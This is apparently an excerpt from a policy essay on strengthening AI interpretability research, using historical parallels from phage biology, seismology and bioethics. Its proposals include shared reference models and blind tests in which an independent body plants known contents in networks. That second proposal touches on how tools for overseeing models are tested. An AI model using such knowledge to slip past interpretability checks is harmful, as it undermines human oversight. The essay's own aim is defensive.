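The cheapest measure is to agree on a few shared models, as phage researchers agreed on a few shared viruses in 1944 at almost no expense. Interpretability researchers have partly begun to do this without planning to. Tan and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 models, for which free sparse autoencoders already exist, and so did Marin-Llobet and Ferrando. A better set would include models of several designs, with their training data and copies saved during training, so that researchers do not neglect something important, as the phage group neglected dormant viruses. Researchers could add a newer model every year or two and keep the old ones for comparison.

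A separate organisation should plant known contents in networks and run blind tests of whether interpretability methods can find them. Seismologists similarly checked their methods against known explosions, and found that a formula based on explosions in Nevada gave the wrong yields in Kazakhstan. Interpretability methods may also fail on models unlike those they were tested on, so the organisation should repeat its tests on each new generation. It should also include networks with nothing planted in them, and it should not sell interpretability tools or build the models it uses.

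Funders who pay for automated research could require working code and data with every finding, and pay to have the code rerun. The standard seismograph network is a good precedent, since its tedious calibration work made the most successful test of the 1960s possible. AI agents could do much of the equivalent checking, while people review a sample and any result that matters for safety.

Some researchers also need salaries that last ten years or more, and short courses and fellowships cannot replace these. In Weaver's day, biophysics lost able young physicists because it offered few permanent jobs. Universities could create these posts in existing computer science departments, and the history of bioethics suggests that a few well-funded centres would be enough to start with.

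Governments should not require any interpretability test until independent researchers have tried it on a representative set of models. Regulators skipped that step with the Ames test. Researchers can prepare now by writing a handbook that lists each method's error rates and the kinds of model it has failed on. The bioethicists had their textbook ready when medical schools needed one, and a regulator in a hurry will probably use whatever exists.

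Outside researchers need a legal right to test their methods on closed models, if necessary inside the companies' offices. A company that can refuse access after an embarrassing result controls what others can check. The few people with secret data on Soviet nuclear yields once had the same kind of control.
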